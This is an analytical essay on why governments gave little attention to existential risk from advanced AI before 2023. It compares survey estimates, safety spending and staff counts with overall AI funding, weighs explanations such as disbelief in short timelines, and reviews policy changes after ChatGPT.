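| To 2013 | Rarely given; Legg said "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" soon after human-level AI | Legg gave even odds by 2028 | Technical research; Hibbard also wanted regulation | At most passing mentions | Mention: Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" |
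| 2014–16 | Mean of 18% in a survey that included AGI specialists | Even odds by 2040 in the same survey | Public money for research, but no broad regulation | Assessment: the White House report said the worry should have "little impact" on policy | Resources: a few safety researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Google |
| 2017–19 | 1% to 10% within a century | Russell expected about eighty years | More research, and cooperation between developers | Assessment: an EU expert group's draft, which it later cut to a short paragraph and a footnote | Commitment: OpenAI's Charter |
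| 2020–22 | Medians of 10% to 30% in two surveys of safety researchers | Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 | Monitoring and technical staff; Grace also argued for slowing down | Legal duty on a US committee to advise on progress towards AGI | Resources: alignment teams, and outside tests of GPT-4 |

The percentages come from different people answering different questions, so they don't show that any one group became more worried. Among AI researchers at large, the median estimate of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2022.

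The size of the gap between attention and urgency depends on the standard of comparison. No government acted as if it faced a 10% chance of catastrophe, but governments did better when judged against researchers' modest requests. By 2022 the United States had an official research priority on value alignment and a committee required to advise the President on AGI, though neither came with a budget for the problem.

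### Money and people around 2017 and 2022

Spending is easier to compare than concern, though the figures are rough. In *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (AI Impacts, 2017), Seb Farquhar added up the budgets of organisations that explicitly worked on existential risk from superintelligent machines. They spent $1.75 million in 2014, almost all of it at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. The total roughly doubled to $3.28 million in 2015 and doubled again to $6.56 million in 2016, when more than 50 organisations had some programme in the area.

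Farquhar forecast $10.5 million in AI safety spending for 2017, while Wiblin gave figures of $9 million and fewer than 100 people working on it. The company figures were the weakest part of Farquhar's total, because he estimated how much time company researchers spent on safety from conversations with some of them and with researchers outside industry. He then assumed that each full-time researcher cost $300,000 a year. He thought DeepMind probably had three or four full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016.

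For late 2022, Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, estimated about 400 full-time staff, with a 90% chance that the true number lay between 200 and 1,000. He combined three counts using the geometric mean, which multiplies three numbers and takes the cube root:

- technical research: 196, 580 and 267, which gives about 312
- governance and strategy: 151, 100 and 81, which gives about 107

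The sum is 419, or about 400 after rounding. The second technical count was much higher than the others, partly because it included a share of academic computer science. Hilton spent about two days on the estimate. The same organisation had given a figure of 300 until 19 December 2022, and it raised the figure because it had a better estimate, not because the field had gained a hundred researchers.

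Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) also gives 400 for 2022, but it is not independent support, because Hilton's third count adapted McAleese's earlier work.

Spending in 2022 can be estimated from the number of staff. In 2016 MIRI had a budget of $1.75 million and seven research fellows, or $250,000 per fellow. At that rate, 400 people would cost $100 million, and Hilton's range of 200 to 1,000 would cost $50 million to $250 million. These figures are plausible, because Hilton had put spending on the worst AI risks at around $50 million in 2020. One new donor, the FTX Future Fund, awarded roughly $30 million to AI safety projects in 2022 before the company behind it collapsed that November.

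For comparison, the US government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. AI Impacts provisionally estimated that investment deals with AI start-ups totalled about $5 billion in 2016 and were growing by around 50% a year, implying $7.5 billion in 2017. According to Stanford University's annual AI Index, federal funding for AI research outside defence was about $1.7 billion in 2022, and private investment in AI worldwide was about $92 billion.

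| | Around 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff on advanced AI risk | Fewer than 100 | 400 (200 to 1,000) |
| Spending on advanced AI risk | $10 million | $100 million ($50 million to $250 million) |
| US federal AI research | $1.1 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Federal research divided by risk spending | 1,100 ÷ 10 = 110 | 1,700 ÷ 100 = 17 (7 to 34) |
| Private investment in AI | $7.5 billion | $92 billion |
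| Private investment divided by risk spending | 7,500 ÷ 10 = 750 | 92,000 ÷ 100 = 920 (about 370 to 1,840) |

The early figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two. McAleese's 2025 model gave more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, while his older model gave fewer than 50. He agreed with a reader that the newer model overstated the early years, because it assumes that every organisation has always had its current number of staff. For example, it counts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, the year the company started. If safety spending in 2017 was between $5 million and $20 million, federal research was 55 to 220 times larger and private investment 375 to 1,500 times larger.

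Spending on advanced AI risk grew about tenfold in five years, much faster than federal spending on AI research. Private investment in AI grew about twelvefold, and the error ranges are too wide to say whether spending on the risk rose or fell relative to it.

These ratios provide little information about governments, because donors and companies paid for nearly all the work on advanced AI risk. They also depend on what each figure includes. Private investment pays for sales staff as well as research, and the 2022 federal figure excludes defence spending, which the 2015 figure included.

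A broader definition of safety would make the ratios much smaller. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counts about 30,000 articles on AI safety between 2017 and 2022, including work on fairness and on explaining what models do. Hilton's 400 people would each have had to write more than twelve articles a year to produce that many, so he must not have counted most of the people who wrote them.

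The ratios also do not show how much spending would have been enough. Wiblin noted that biomedical research received 26,000 times as much money, but nobody thinks the two should receive equal funding. He also reported a surplus of funding and a shortage of researchers in 2017, so doubling the budget would not have doubled the work. McAleese, who took such comparisons from a chatbot with web search, later suggested that a few thousand people might be enough, since about 3,000 researchers worked on the Human Genome Project.

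### Counting words in parliamentary records

Legislators in 81 countries mentioned AI nearly 6.5 times as often in 2022 as in 2016, according to the AI Index. That count includes speeches about medical scans and farm machinery, so it shows growing interest in AI but not necessarily in advanced AI risk.

Searching for narrower terms creates other problems. In the US Congress, "AGI" usually means adjusted gross income, a figure on a tax return. "Existential" is just as unreliable. Thierer (2023) complained in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* that critics of technology apply it to social media. A politician could also describe machines escaping human control without using either term. A count would mean little unless someone read each result in context.

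### Disbelief in short timelines

In *Why don't governments seem to mind* (December 2021), Ozzie Gooen asked why officials seemed so relaxed about companies that openly said they were trying to build AGI. He thought officials would react very differently to a company that announced a private nuclear arsenal. When asked what government concern would look like, he suggested politicians discussing AGI in public, intelligence officers attending meetings about it, detailed official reports, and laws that mentioned it.

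When Gooen wrote his post, an American law mentioning AGI had been in force for almost a year, and the British government had promised three months earlier to take non-aligned AGI seriously. His post mentions neither. He said he was no expert on government, but he was the kind of person who might have been expected to notice, which suggests that these texts received little publicity.

The explanation with the most direct evidence is that officials did not expect AGI soon. Obama's advisers called it very unlikely within twenty years, and a 2019 Government Accountability Office article was similarly doubtful. Haydn Belfield, who worked on AI policy, gave this reason in reply to Gooen and added that governments plan badly for possibilities several decades away.

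Another reader, Greg Colbourn, objected that Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky had forecast a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. Colbourn argued that if people heard there was that chance of aliens landing within fifteen years, they ought to do all they could to prepare immediately. David Manheim expected that governments would argue and commission studies even if they had reliable evidence that aliens would arrive in ten years.

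As Manheim's joke suggests, this explanation has a weakness, because governments also neglect dangers they know are real and near. Jackson Wagner, another reader, gave the example of pandemics. In the second year of Covid-19, governments were still doing little to improve ventilation and protective equipment for the next pandemic, although neither required a scientific breakthrough. A government that believed AGI was ten years away might therefore have done little about it too.

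### Disagreement among experts and doubts about companies

Officials who asked experts for advice could get conflicting answers, as the split in the EU's expert group showed. Researchers' views were changing slowly. After a leading machine-learning conference in December 2017, the safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna wrote, in a passage quoted by the Future of Life Institute, that near-term safety was "now mainstream" and long-term safety was "slowly going mainstream".

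Disagreement among experts gave officials a reason to wait but did not require them to. It can also be a reason for a government to fund research, as the group's first draft had recommended.

Gooen assumed that governments dismissed companies' claims about AGI as overconfident marketing. When his post appeared on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, most commenters thought AGI was unrealistic. One reader of the original post pointed out that DeepMind had sold for only about $400 million in 2014, which suggested that investors didn't expect it to transform the world.

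The same reader later pointed out, against his own argument, that Anthropic had just raised $124 million with few staff and no public product. Gooen thought most of that money came from people close to effective altruism, who already took AGI seriously, so it was weak evidence about ordinary investors. The marketing explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mainly from online discussion, and officials may have had other reasons for ignoring the companies' plans.

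Some agencies may have paid attention without saying so. Manheim pointed out that the US Defense Department is not supposed to interfere publicly in domestic business, and that the FBI can enforce only existing laws. Internal documents could show whether any of them studied the subject in private.

### Few advocates and modest requests

Other concerns about AI had much better representation. The US Chamber of Commerce spoke for business, while trade unions and consumer organisations had seats in the EU's expert group. In 2022, 80,000 Hours counted about three quarters of the people working on advanced AI risk as technical researchers, leaving about 100 worldwide for strategy, governance and advocacy.

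This imbalance was partly deliberate. Farquhar found in 2017 that organisations did little outreach because they feared presenting the problem unhelpfully. Spending on strategy had grown by about 20% in 2016, while spending on the whole field had doubled. Wiblin warned that policy work could easily do more harm than good, for example by encouraging an arms race.

When Open Philanthropy reviewed what a donor could do about the risk, it suggested technical research, research on law and policy, and education, but not campaigning for a law. It later gave a five-year grant of $55 million to start CSET in Washington in 2019, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*. But CSET studied AI and national security broadly, not only the risk from advanced AI, and an official could use its research to argue for faster development.

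Hardly anybody asked for a binding rule on developers, which helps explain why no government imposed one. But modest requests don't explain why the United States failed to fund value-alignment research, which researchers had asked for in 2016 and officials listed as a priority that year.

### What changed in 2023

Attention rose quickly after the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In April the British government announced £100 million (about $125 million) for a taskforce on large general-purpose models, to develop British capabilities as well as safety. This was more than the rough estimate of total spending on advanced AI risk in 2022.

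In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. In November, 28 countries, including the United States, Britain and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration together with the EU. The risks it lists include problems of control and alignment with human intent.

The main arguments for concern had not changed much. Good had described the intelligence explosion in 1965, and Bostrom's book was nearly nine years old, so governments could have acted on these arguments earlier. But officials could now use a system that wrote essays and code, and within four months GPT-4 was noticeably better. This made it harder to dismiss developers' ambitions as marketing or to assume that AGI was a problem for the next generation.

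AI researchers also came to expect advanced AI sooner. In AI Impacts' late 2023 survey, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in its analysis of the 2022 survey. The median chance they gave of an extremely bad outcome remained 5%. Governments had therefore started to act when researchers' timelines had shortened but their estimate of the danger had barely changed. This supports the view that one reason for the earlier lack of attention was doubt that advanced AI would arrive soon.

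Experts still disagreed in 2023, so disagreement alone cannot have prevented action before then. But officials could no longer assume that the field's most eminent researchers were unworried. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, left Google in May to speak freely about the dangers. Yoshua Bengio, who had shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, signed the open letter.

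Concern about present harms continued. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI dealt with discrimination, privacy and jobs as well as dangerous models. Governments could evidently attend to both, although by then advanced AI risk had famous advocates.

It is harder to judge how much the size of the requests mattered. The open letter asked for a government moratorium if developers refused to pause, which was far more than MIRI had wanted in 2016. Governments didn't impose one, but they started spending money and hiring experts. Researchers might have obtained both earlier by asking for more. But the letter attracted attention partly because ChatGPT had already made people interested in AI, and the same letter might have been ignored in 2019.

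Several things changed within a few months in 2023, so that year's events are not enough to isolate a single cause. They best support a combination of disbelief in short timelines and doubt about what companies could build. Gooen had said in 2021 that inattention in the American government could change "dramatically and quickly".

### Congress after ChatGPT

Even this greater attention had limits. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held on AI in 2023 and 2024. She grouped about 15 hours of testimony by theme and found three common assumptions:

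- AI will bring enormous benefits.
- Nobody can stop its development.
- American companies need to stay ahead of other countries.

Leach concluded that industry witnesses had promoted these assumptions and senators had adopted them. She counted ten industry representatives among 16 participants but elsewhere gave the number of witnesses as 21, so the industry's exact share is unclear. She regards much of the talk about AGI as hype, and was more concerned about senators neglecting present harms than about them neglecting a loss of control.

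One of her examples shows that disbelief in short timelines is not the whole explanation. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, yet he did not expect a pause and compared the industry to a gold rush. His belief that AGI was close gave him a reason to hold hearings, but he was still not persuaded that anyone could slow it down.

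*What Washington Says About AGI* covers the members of the Congress elected in 2024. Its author used two AI models, Claude to search for each member's public statements on AI and GPT-4o to score how seriously the member took AGI. About 20 of the 535 members (4%) appeared to take AGI seriously. Claude found no substantial quotations about AI from 151 members (28%).

The author describes seven of the 21 people listed as taking AGI seriously as mainly worried about losing a race to China or not focused on safety, so not everyone on the list would count as concerned about advanced AI risk. Three of those most concerned about safety had some technical training: Bill Foster, a physicist; Ted Lieu, who has a computer science degree; and Don Beyer, who was studying machine learning in his seventies. This fits the idea that officials need some expertise to take the subject seriously, though three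 people are a small sample.

The author checked many of the quotations and found few errors, but acknowledged that the scores were noisy. A reader who worked in politics added that members may say one thing and vote for another. The figures are still a useful baseline, because if so few members of Congress were discussing AGI years after ChatGPT, it is not surprising that few did in 2016.

### Whether low attention was reasonable

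In governments' defense, nobody before 2020 knew how to build AGI, and the median AI researcher thought a disaster unlikely. Wiblin acknowledged that AGI might be built with methods completely different from existing ones, which would make earlier safety research obsolete. He also cited the economist Robin Hanson, who expected machines to overtake people so gradually that no single developer would become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

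Thierer adds that caution also does harm, because products that regulators block can't cure diseases or create jobs, and engineers learn less when they can't try things. He cites historians who blame regulation for halting progress in nuclear power. He also warns of "threat inflation", meaning attempts to create more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify. Alignment researchers were vulnerable to this charge because the people who estimated the danger often worked for organisations that raised money to reduce it.

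Wiblin answered that people buy fire insurance without being sure their house will burn down. This argument can look strong on his numbers. Suppose the risk of catastrophe this century was 5%, the middle of his range. He guessed that doubling the effort, which then cost about $10 million a year, would reduce the risk by around 1%. One per cent of 5% is 0.05%, or one chance in 2,000. If the catastrophe would have killed all 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, that is equivalent to saving 3.75 million lives. An extra $10 million a year for a century comes to $1 billion, or less than $300 per life. American regulators at the time were willing to impose costs of around $10 million to prevent one death.

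A sceptic can reject the result by rejecting a single input. If research in 2017 had no effect on machines built decades later, the extra money saved nobody. Wiblin's 1% was a guess that no experiment could test. The same method would also justify spending on any imagined disaster if someone gave it a small probability and a large enough death toll.

Separating cheap preparation from restrictions on development resolves much of this dispute. Thierer's objections are strong against a law that stops companies from training models, but they hardly apply to hiring a dozen officials who understand those models. Obama's advisers themselves thought it prudent to pay some attention to superintelligence. Given what they knew in 2016, they had good reasons not to regulate AGI, but much weaker ones for leaving value-alignment research without a budget. Those reasons weakened further in 2020, when GPT-3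 showed that one system could do many kinds of task.

Developers are harder to defend on these grounds than officials, many of whom sincerely thought AGI was remote. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to build AGI, and some had said that it could end human life. They could not use disbelief as an excuse, so the case for their conduct depends on whether a competitor would have done worse.
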